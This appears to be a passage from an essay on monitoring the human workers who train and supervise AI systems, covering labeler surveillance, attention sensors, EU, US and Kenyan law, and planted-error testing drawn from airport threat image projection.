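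Monitored workers reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking off, wasting the employer's resources and mistreating colleagues, even though monitoring is supposed to reduce it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers may be retaliating against the employer for a sign of distrust. Another possible explanation is that employers monitor more closely where people already misbehave.

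Newer studies link monitoring to both benefits and harms. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, followed 223 employees in China and found that monitoring was associated with better performance, whether it was meant to develop people or prevent misconduct. *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, a survey of 3,508 Canadian workers, linked feeling watched to distress and lower job satisfaction, through other sources of stress. Neither study was an experiment, so they can't show that monitoring caused these differences.

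### Screenshots, idle time and webcams

Companies already monitor many of the people who train AI, mostly by tracking their computer activity rather than their brain activity. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, requires them to run a program called Insightful while they work. It tracks their active time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects other signs of activity. Mercor reviews "extended idle periods" and "low or simulated activity", and may cut or reverse payments, remove people from projects or suspend their accounts. Mercor says that clients pay for real hours of work by the person they hired, and that honest workers benefit when others can't cheat.

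These are legitimate aims, particularly when a labeler can paste in an answer from a chatbot. But a labeler who spends four minutes carefully reading a long answer without touching the mouse can look idle. That gives her a reason to move the mouse needlessly, or to stop the timer and read without pay.

Scale AI's platform Outlier, with more than 900,000 freelancers, apparently collects more. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the company in four countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face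 to another company. Scale AI rejected the allegations, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, had to keep his webcam and tracking software on while he labeled images, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. He doesn't know whether the company stored the pictures of him.

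Workers' pay and future work can depend on monitoring data. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), workers at outsourcing firms described being scored on tasks per hour, accuracy, decision speed and idle time. They said managers used the scores to decide on shifts, bonuses, contract renewals and discipline. These accounts came from a confidential survey that spread through messaging groups, so they can't show how common the practice is. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports similar problems among US data workers, including unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

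The case of one remote office worker suggests what constant filming might be like. She alleges that her employer, a healthcare company in New Jersey, fired her after she objected to software that photographed her about 160 times a day, or once every three minutes. Her doctor had cited anxiety and flare-ups of lupus, according to Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026). No court had ruled on her claim when the article was published.

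### Why agreement means little here

Scale AI responded to the complaints by saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). Ravid and colleagues did find that people had more positive attitudes to monitoring when employers were open about it. But agreement is good evidence that someone accepts the monitoring only if she could have refused without losing much.

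Many labelers could not afford to refuse monitoring. In a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), nine in ten were worried about their future, and they had earned around $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. The sample was small and voluntary, and the survey took place during mass layoffs, so the worry may have been unusually widespread. In the US, 22% of data workers said that low pay had led to a period of homelessness, according to union research cited by Futurism.

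The way this work is organised makes refusal harder still. A company can get rid of a freelancer without dismissing her or giving a reason, simply by not sending her any more tasks. Some Kenyan firms put people "on the bench", keeping them on call without pay, sometimes for months. Wilkins, in *Short Changed*, describes AI companies that scrapped thousands of contracts and resumed the work at much lower rates. Under these conditions, a labeler who declines a webcam may never learn whether that is why her tasks stopped.

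A software engineer who supervises coding agents is usually in a stronger position to refuse monitoring than a worker on a labeling platform, since her employer would have to replace her. So signing the same consent form can be a real choice for her but hardly one for the platform worker. An employer should be able to justify the monitoring without relying on signed consent.

### Looking away from disturbing material

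Some labelers must look closely at things most people would avoid. Kanyugi told AFP (2025) that labelers have to "zoom into the wounds of dead people" and outline them, and that they received no mental health support. An attention monitor would record a lapse whenever labelers tried to limit their exposure in the obvious ways, by looking away, blurring the picture or pausing before the next one.

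A labeler who reviews 200 such images in an eight-hour shift and looks away for ten seconds after each one spends 33 minutes, or 7% of her shift, with her eyes off the screen. A monitor that used the 3.5-second limit for European cars would raise 200 alarms for her, even if she labeled every image correctly, and none for a colleague who never looked away.

Software that treats physiological arousal as engagement could give labelers better scores for being upset. A picture of a dead child, for example, may raise a labeler's heart rate and make her sweat. If she later became numb to such pictures, her score might fall. Either way, the employer would have a record of how she reacts to trauma, which she may not want anyone to see.

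The Kenyan moderators' experience suggests that this conflict occurs in practice. Some said that their employers applied speed and accuracy targets even to disturbing material. One man from Tigray, a region of Ethiopia, had to judge ambiguous posts about the war there while it was affecting his own people. He struggled to meet the targets, and his bonuses fell.

An employer could solve this with a button that blurs the image and stops the monitor, with no loss of pay and no need to give a reason. Setting the software to ignore every glance away wouldn't work, because a labeler may also be looking at her phone. Some people would use the button to check their messages, but that seems a minor drawback, and the employer can still find out whether their labels are correct.

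Looking away does make people worse at some tasks. Nobody can trace the edge of a wound without seeing it, and a moderator who blurs a video might miss a detail that identifies the victim. But deciding whether a picture shows a corpse may take only a glance or a blurred thumbnail. The employer should work out how much people need to see for each task before deciding what counts as inattention.

### Eight tutors and a dull task

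The job itself may be the reason overseers stop paying attention. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymous conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

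The tutors had a light workload and plenty of freedom in how they did the task, but they still called it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One said the problem was not how much time it took but that it took time "for the wrong reasons".

The tutors' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them to change the assistant, so for the first two months the comments had no effect on it. The tutors also didn't know what standard to apply. One noticed that he had criticised something in one chat and its opposite in another. And because the conversations were anonymous, the tutors felt cut off from the students, who were the reason they enjoyed tutoring.

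In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

Tutors liked choosing what to review, and one said sharing conversations created "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their role and the effect of their work, rose for seven of the eight and stayed the same for the other. But seven rated the task as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because the sharing feature made them notice what was missing. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers conclude that no interface can fix this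 if the comments rarely change the system.

The study had eight participants, no comparison group and only about three weeks of the new interface, so it can't show how well any of these changes work. It also didn't measure attention or how many errors people caught. It does suggest why an alarm might fail with someone who has stopped reading. An alarm could have alerted a tutor that her mind was wandering, but she would have returned to the same conversation, still doubting whether anybody would use her comment.

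The tutors wanted more feedback, but in Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring systems that gave workers feedback were more strongly associated with stress (0.27) and lower job satisfaction (−0.31), although these figures come from only four and two samples respectively. The type of feedback probably explains the difference. The tutors wanted to know what their work had achieved, while monitoring systems usually report things such as how much people have done. An attention score would be feedback of the second type.

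### How readings could help a reviewer

There is a good case for collecting some readings anyway, because overseeing AI can be exhausting and managers may not notice. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which people with a lot of AI to oversee had 12% more mental fatigue. Some described a "fog" and had to leave their computers to recover. Hallsworth proposes measuring mental load, limiting how many AI systems one person supervises, and setting aside time without any oversight work. He doesn't say the measurement has to come from a sensor, and a short questionnaire might be enough.

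Sensors would be most useful for finding out whether a shift is too long, because errors that make a single alarm unreliable matter less in a large group. The earlier hypothetical monitor had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so the share of minutes it flags is

0.8 × lapsed share + 0.1 × attentive share.

If reviewers lapse in 5% of minutes during their second hour and 15% during their seventh, the monitor flags 13.5% of minutes in the second hour and 20.5% in the seventh. One reviewer would set off about eight alarms in the second hour and twelve in the seventh, a difference that could easily be chance. Fifty reviewers would set off about 405 and 615, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Unless the monitor itself gets worse during the day, the employer would have good grounds to shorten the shift without knowing who had lapsed.

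Readings could also defend someone who is blamed for a system's failure. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they had no real power to influence. If a supervisor approved a harmful file because the prompt showed only its harmless name, a gaze record showing that she studied the prompt for 40 seconds might support her claim that the prompt was at fault. But the same recording could hurt her case if it showed her glancing at the window just before she clicked, even if the glance made no difference. Letting her decide whether to release the recording helps only partly, because her employer may take a refusal as an admission.

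The third benefit is rest. A drowsiness alarm could prompt the kind of break that restored Mackworth's observers, but only if the break is paid. Workers who are paid by the task, or whose employers deduct idle time, lose money when they rest, so they have good reason to ignore the alarm or avoid setting it off.

### Protective and punitive use

The same camera can serve either purpose. Ravid and colleagues sort monitoring by its stated purpose, how specific the data are, who may use the data and how much workers know about the monitoring, among other features. For attention readings, the differences would look roughly like this.

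| | Protective use | Punitive use |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the readings | The reviewer sees her own; a safety officer or worker representative sees group averages | Her manager, and perhaps the client |
| In what form | Averages for each hour of the shift, in groups large enough to hide individuals | A score or ranking for each person, with video |
| For how long | Individual readings until the end of the shift, averages for a few months | As long as they might support a disciplinary case |
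| With what consequences | A paid break, a shorter shift or fewer agents to supervise | Lower pay, fewer tasks or dismissal |

Some evidence suggests that the purpose of monitoring matters. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, monitoring to judge performance was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20), while monitoring for administration or safety was not (0.05). Monitoring to judge performance was also associated with somewhat better performance on people's main tasks (0.20), though results varied widely between studies. Stress was about as high whatever the purpose, but none of the studies of monitoring for workers' own development measured it. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers will find a camera less stressful because it is there for their benefit.

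Using the measurements to punish reviewers also makes false alarms more harmful. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary break wastes ten minutes, but if it leads to a pay deduction, a reviewer who was doing her job loses money. Reviewers who wear glasses might lose the most.

Protective use also has a drawback for the employer, because managers who see only group averages can't verify that a particular supervisor was attentive when she approved a particular command. Many of them would want the sensor for that purpose. They will be tempted to keep individual records in case they need them later, which would confirm reviewers' suspicion that the scores may count when jobs are cut. Deleting individual readings at the end of each shift is more convincing than promising not to look at them, particularly if a union or an outside auditor can check that the readings are gone.

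## What the law requires and forbids

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems. An employer might cite this requirement to justify keeping attention records, arguing that oversight means little without proof that somebody was paying attention. But the Act also bans some of the software that an employer might use to get that proof.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

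Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much, which is known as automation bias.

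The article concerns what the system and its provider enable overseers to do, and it does not require proof that overseers are paying attention. Training or a well-designed screen could make them aware of over-reliance. A provider could in principle include a sensor among its oversight measures, but it is not obliged to.

The article does require an extra check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border control and asylum. Lawmakers didn't want to rely on one reviewer here, so they required a second one rather than physiological monitoring.

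Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover high-risk uses such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed this to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, *Article 113* sets the date at 2 August 2028. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected.

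Even then, Article 14 will not cover most labelers, red-teamers and supervisors of coding agents, because general chatbot training and ordinary programming are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

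The most detailed guide to the ban is the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include virtual workspaces and self-employed contractors, so a freelancer who labels data at home has the same protection as an office worker. It limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include eye tracking, heartbeat, EEG and typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers inferring a labeler's mood from how she types, but not from the text of her comments.

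This broad reading of "biometric" can be challenged. Under data-protection law, data is biometric only if it can identify a person. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that one of the AI Act's recitals calls for interpreting the Act's definition in light of this narrower one. If a court did so, the ban might not cover gaze data that can't identify anyone.

The ban also covers only AI systems. A classifier that learns from a reviewer's brain activity is clearly one, but a program that only calculates the engagement index described earlier might not be, because the index is a fixed ratio of three numbers. I would not rely on that argument to justify a monitoring programme.

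### Drowsiness, attention, boredom, engagement and stress

Whether the ban applies to a monitor depends largely on what its software infers. The Commission's examples settle some cases but not others.

| What the software infers | The Commission's nearest example | Likely position for an AI overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Detecting a pilot's or driver's fatigue | Outside the ban |
| Where the eyes point | Eye tracking in an online exam | Outside the ban |
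| Attention | Inferring students' "interest and attention" | Uncertain |
| Boredom | Measuring employees' boredom | Banned without a specific danger |
| Engagement | Assessing employees' motivation | Probably banned |
| Stress | General monitoring of stress at work | Banned |

Drowsiness is the easiest case because the Act treats fatigue, like pain, as a physical state. The ban therefore doesn't cover a camera that calculates PERCLOS to detect that a reviewer is falling asleep, whether or not anyone's safety is at stake. But approval fatigue, despite its name, isn't a physical state, and an employer couldn't make boredom detection legal by calling it fatigue detection.

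The rules on measuring attention are less clear. The Commission allows a university to track where students look during an online exam, because this infers no emotion, but says that using emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention is prohibited. The second example already assumes an emotion recognition system, so it leaves open whether attention alone counts as an emotion. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission accepts a car system that detects when a driver "loses focus", but it explains this as drowsiness, falling asleep or sudden health problems, which does not cover a supervisor who is awake but distracted.

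Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, considers attentiveness, focus and boredom relevant to the definition of emotion recognition. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that its guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice. Until the court rules, an employer would take a real legal risk by using software that turns EEG into an attention score.

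A gaze record is legally safer if it describes only where the overseer looked ("her eyes were on the command for four seconds") and leaves out inferences about her state of mind ("she was interested in the command"). The first kind of statement is also the only one that an eye tracker can support with much confidence.

The rules on stress and boredom are clearer. The Commission rejects general stress monitoring, even when an employer presents it as a health measure, and also rejects software for detecting burnout or depression. An employer may measure boredom or anxiety only if stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, for example when someone works with dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, the employer may not use the data to judge the person's work.

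The Commission accepts emotion recognition for personal training in a call centre, provided the results don't reach human resources staff and have no effect on the working relationship. An employer might try to justify private feedback for reviewers in the same way, but a monitor that runs all day, every day would be hard to present as training.

### Is bad AI output a safety risk?

An employer could argue that monitoring overseers is a safety measure because inattentive ones endanger the public. The Commission restricts "safety" to the protection of life and health, and gives theft and fraud as examples of risks that don't count. It doesn't specify whose life or health, so the argument has some chance of succeeding.

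Suppose a woman supervises an AI system that controls a chemical plant, and she has two minutes to stop it before it releases a toxic gas. A lapse in her attention could kill people, as a driver's could. If she instead supervises a coding agent that might delete a customer database, a lapse could cost millions of euros, but the damage would be to property. The employer has a better argument if the database holds hospital records, though it would need to show how the deletion would put patients at risk.

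A labeler's work is further removed from any injury. If she carelessly prefers a chatbot answer with bad medical advice, her choice is one of thousands used to train a reward model, and the developer can still test the chatbot before releasing it. Her lapse could conceivably harm someone's health, but comparing it with a lapse at a dangerous machine is a stretch.

Even when there is a real risk to life, the Commission requires that safety monitoring be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers. The test is objective, and the employer's own "needs" don't count. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive measure, such as a second reviewer or an automatic block on dangerous commands, would achieve the same purpose. The weak evidence that sensor readings predict whether overseers catch errors is a legal problem, because an employer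 can hardly show that a device is necessary without showing that it works.

I therefore expect the safety exception to cover a few overseers of physically dangerous systems, and very few labelers or programmers. Employers also can't reuse safety readings to set pay or choose whom to dismiss, which would rule out much of what they might want from the data.

### Monitors outside the ban

A monitor that isn't banned can still be high-risk under the AI Act if it is an AI system that monitors or evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. In a footnote to its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies this to measurements of fatigue, brain waves and heart rate when an employer uses them to judge performance, but not when the purpose is purely medical or safety-related. A drowsiness camera could therefore be high-risk if a manager uses it to rank reviewers, but not if it only wakes a night-shift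 worker whose job is to prevent injuries.

The Commission also exempts systems that help workers with their tasks, alert only the worker, and don't pressure her to produce more. This exemption favours the private warnings discussed in the previous section. But a smart watch that detects boredom still counts as emotion recognition, even if only the wearer sees the result.

From December 2027, Article 14 will also apply to high-risk monitors. An employer that used one on its AI overseers would then need someone to oversee the monitor and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

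According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission published this draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The details may therefore change.

### Data protection and consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any record linked to an identifiable worker, including a log of clicks. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. A gaze record used only to check whether a reviewer looked at a command may therefore be ordinary personal data under the GDPR, although the Commission treats it as biometric under the AI Act.

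EEG is more likely to count as health data, since doctors use it to diagnose epilepsy. A drowsiness score might qualify too if it reveals a sleep disorder or the effects of a medicine. An employer can process health data only under one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law, and a business reason alone isn't enough.

Employers can rarely rely on consent to process workers' data, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers this unlikely in most employment situations, since workers may fear the consequences of refusing. One exception it gives is filming in an office, where staff can validly agree to appear if those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty. By that standard, a reviewer could validly consent to an EEG headset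 only if refusing would not change her tasks or pay.

For ordinary personal data, an employer can instead rely on a legitimate interest, but it must weigh this against the worker's rights. The Future of Privacy Forum describes how the Hungarian regulator enforced this requirement in 2022 against Budapest Bank, which had used AI to analyse emotions in voice recordings. The regulator called for a separate assessment of the effect on employees because of their subordinate position, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so an employer can't assume that its monitoring is lawful just because the data aren't biometric.

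### Labelers on online platforms

Freelance labelers in the EU have another protection that may be stronger than the AI Act's ban. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, forbids digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of people who work through them.

This rule does not require the data to be biometric and has no exception for medical or safety reasons. It also covers psychological states, which seem to include boredom, engagement and probably attention. Drowsiness is less clear because it is partly a physical state.

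The rule could apply even to interaction logs, with no camera involved. A record that a labeler didn't move her mouse for four minutes is data about her activity, but if the platform's software then labels her "disengaged", that label is data about her psychological state. A platform that wants to stay within the rule should probably keep the log but not use it to score her engagement.

The directive covers paid work that a platform organises, online or in a particular place, and protects self-employed people as well as employees. It therefore covers a freelancer who labels data in Spain for an American platform, as long as the platform uses automated monitoring or decision systems. It doesn't cover an engineer who supervises coding agents for an ordinary employer, or a labeler in Nairobi. Platforms must also carry out data-protection impact assessments and may not collect personal data while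 someone isn't working, according to Mondaq's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them*.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a government misses the deadline, a freelancer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so her protection depends on where she lives.

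### Biometric and neural data in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's ban on inferring emotions. Several states protect biometric or neural data, but some of these laws do not cover people at work.

| State law | Data covered | Does it reach employees? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the iris, retina, hand or face | Yes |
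| California, Consumer Privacy Act (neural data added in 2024) | Personal data in general, with extra rights over neural data | Yes, at businesses above certain thresholds |
| Colorado, Privacy Act (neural data added in 2024) | Neural data used for identification | No |
| Colorado, separate biometric amendment (in force since July 2025) | Biometric identifiers | Yes |
| Connecticut, Data Privacy Act (neural data added in 2025) | Neural data from the central nervous system | No |

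The Illinois law requires a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for damages. But an employer may make signing the release a condition of the job, which European regulators would be very unlikely to consider free consent. The law matters for webcam eye tracking if the software maps the geometry of the reviewer's face to find her eyes, but it doesn't mention brain activity.

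California's definition of neural data covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it includes an EEG recording but not an attention score calculated from a webcam image. Reviewers in California, including contractors, have rights to notice and access and can limit some uses of sensitive data, but the law doesn't stop an employer from introducing an EEG headset.

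Colorado's protection for neural data excludes people acting in an employment context. It also covers only data used for identification, and attention scores usually aren't used that way. The state's biometric amendment does cover employees. It lets employers require employees to consent to biometric collection for a few purposes, such as secure access, recording working hours and safety, but not for tracking how long they spend using a piece of software.

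### UNESCO and Kenya

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. It also covers other bodily data, such as eye movements, when used to infer mental states. The recommendation isn't binding, so a labeler can't sue under it, but governments may draw on it when they write laws.

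In Kenya, where many labelers work, the main protection is the Data Protection Act of 2019. It classes biometric and health data as sensitive, and its definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics without requiring that they identify anyone. Gaze and EEG recordings could therefore qualify more easily than under the GDPR. A company that relies on consent must be able to prove that workers gave it, and making the work conditional on unnecessary data collection can count as evidence that the consent was not free. Workers also have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone, such as an automatic suspension for low attention.

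The Kenyan law applies to foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, so a platform can't avoid it by having its headquarters in San Francisco. The EU's AI Act might also cover some Kenyan workers, because it applies to companies established in the EU and to foreign ones whose AI output is used there. A firm in Nairobi that sent its labelers' boredom scores to a client in Berlin could fall under the ban, though this reading is untested.

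### The three kinds of monitoring compared

| Rule | Eye tracking | EEG | Interaction logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Gaze position and drowsiness outside; boredom inside; attention uncertain | Drowsiness outside; boredom and stress inside; attention uncertain | Outside, unless AI infers emotions from typing or movement |
| AI Act high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Apply if AI evaluates workers | Apply if AI evaluates workers | Apply if AI evaluates workers |
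| GDPR | Personal data, with extra protection if it identifies someone or reveals health | Probably health data | Personal data |
| Platform Work Directive | No data on psychological state | No data on psychological state | No data on psychological state, probably including engagement scores |
| Illinois | Written release if the software scans the face or iris | Not covered | Not covered |
| California | Personal data | Sensitive neural data | Personal data |
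| Kenya | Probably sensitive | Probably sensitive | Personal data; typing rhythm may be sensitive |
| UNESCO (not binding) | Covered when used to infer mental states | Covered | Less clear |

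## Measuring catches directly with planted errors

Besides checking a sensor with planted errors, an employer can use them instead of one, by counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports have used this method for more than 20 years, and researchers have studied how well it works there.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of passengers' bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. At many airports, software therefore inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into 1 to 4% of the scans, a technique known as threat image projection. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system tells her at once whether she spotted a fake. If so, she looks at the scan again with the fake removed; otherwise, someone inspects the bag. She also gets a message when she misses a fake. In the EU, officers who score below a threshold must do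 extra training, and some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether officers' scores on inserted images predict how well they find real items. They compared about 1.2 million insertions, seen by 728 officers at one airport over four years, with almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests. An officer whose insertion score was one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore predict performance with real items, but only moderately. Officers also caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so someone who catches 90% of inserted weapons probably catches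 fewer than 90% of real ones.

It is harder to tell whether the fakes make officers better at their job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as in how well they trained officers.

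### People miss more when targets are rare

Inserted weapons could improve detection because they make weapons less rare. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect is separate from the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been working.

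*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The average shift may be exaggerated, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones. But the shift tended to be larger when target frequency differed more. In most of the studies, 2 to 5% of images contained targets, while the agent supervisor in the earlier example gets one dangerous request in a thousand, so the effect on her could be worse than in the laboratory.

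Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 trials that always contained a target, then showed students where it had been. In the version with eye tracking, students found 76% of the ordinary targets in blocks with added trials and 68% in blocks without them. False alarms did not increase significantly.

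In another version of the experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters in the added trials got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at letters that resembled the one planted most often. An employer who plants only file deletions might therefore teach supervisors to notice deletions, but not a command that sends a password to a stranger's server. Commands vary much more than letters, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a mixture of weapons would make people better at finding weapons in general.

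Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when people get it. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people about planted targets they missed. But Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect when people got feedback after every item, probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was there. A coding tool should therefore tell a supervisor when she has approved a planted danger, but not confirm each correct approval.

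Monitoring people more closely seems to help less with rare targets. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people got live feedback, based on their gaze, about which parts of the display they had not searched. The feedback did not make their searches more thorough or reduce the low-prevalence effect. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect either.

Planting targets doesn't always work, and it can have drawbacks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieves. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also caused more false alarms.

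### Hidden test items in data labeling

Companies that buy labels also mix items with known answers, often called golden questions, into a labeler's batch, then retrain or remove people who get too many wrong. These items are easy to make when the task is to say whether a picture contains a bicycle. When a labeler compares two chatbot answers, there is often no correct choice, so the company has to create one. It can show a good answer alongside a copy with a false date or a reversed conclusion. PreferRead's labelers tended to skip the ends of answers, so a false claim in the last sentence would be a good test of whether someone read that far.

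Such items detect carelessness but reveal little about a labeler's judgment in close cases. The result also depends heavily on the kind of error planted. The workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures for Beck and colleagues caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot, so a company that planted only swapped digits would have thought the workers very reliable.

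A catch rate on its own also rewards reviewers for rejecting too much. A reviewer who rejects every request catches every planted error but is useless. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that some airport officers never raised an alarm on a bag without an inserted threat, while one did so for 19% of such bags. Some of those alarms may have been justified, but officers clearly differed in how readily they raised them. An employer therefore also has to measure how often each reviewer rejects harmless requests.

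### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors. Her measured catch rate is 80%, but with so few errors, luck can change that figure a lot. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate, calculated with Wilson's method (which suits small samples), runs from about 58% to 92%.

The number of planted errors needed for a given margin of error is approximately

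n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

where p is the true catch rate. The worst case is a catch rate of 50%, because the results then vary most. For a margin of ten percentage points, the employer needs 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96 planted errors. If the true rate is 80%, about 62 are enough.

The table shows how long this takes if each reviewer gets one planted error per working day and catches 80% of them.

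| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | One reviewer | Team of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 20 days | Less than a day |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 50 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 100 days | 2 days |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 400 days | 8 days |

The employer can measure a team's catch rate within days, but needs months to measure an individual's. How useful the team's rate is depends on how varied the planted errors are. If 100 people all see the same dangerous command, the employer learns how reliably the team catches that command, but little about any other.

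Ranking individual reviewers for dismissals or bonuses after 20 planted errors each would be unfair, because chance alone can produce large differences in their scores. If all 50 reviewers had a true catch rate of exactly 80%, about four would catch 13 or fewer errors, and three or four would catch at least 19.

Buser and colleagues studied this problem with real officers. They calculated reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that comes from real differences in skill. A reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, took about 100 insertions per officer as long as the average officer caught fewer than 90% of them. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the individual, and ideally more than 0.9. If r is the current reliability and the employer plants k times as many errors, the new reliability is

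k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With four times as many insertions, a reliability of 0.7 rises to 2.8 / 3.1, or about 0.9. But the average officer saw only 345 insertions in six months. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 in the last half-year of the study, and no officer saw that many.

Reliability also suffers if the planted errors are too easy, because nearly everyone catches nearly all of them. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, 333 officers who checked cabin bags caught almost all the inserted threats, and their scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 even after seven months. For another 74 officers, who checked hold luggage with harder images, the correlation reached 0.70 within one month.

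### Recognising a planted error

Reviewers may learn what planted errors look like and stop looking for real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 X-ray images into which software had inserted threats. They judged that 34% of the images had a badly positioned object or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inserted in a bag.

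The equivalent for a coding agent would be a request to delete the customer database while the agent is fixing a typo on a web page. A more convincing planted error would take a command the agent was about to run and change one detail, such as the folder it deletes.

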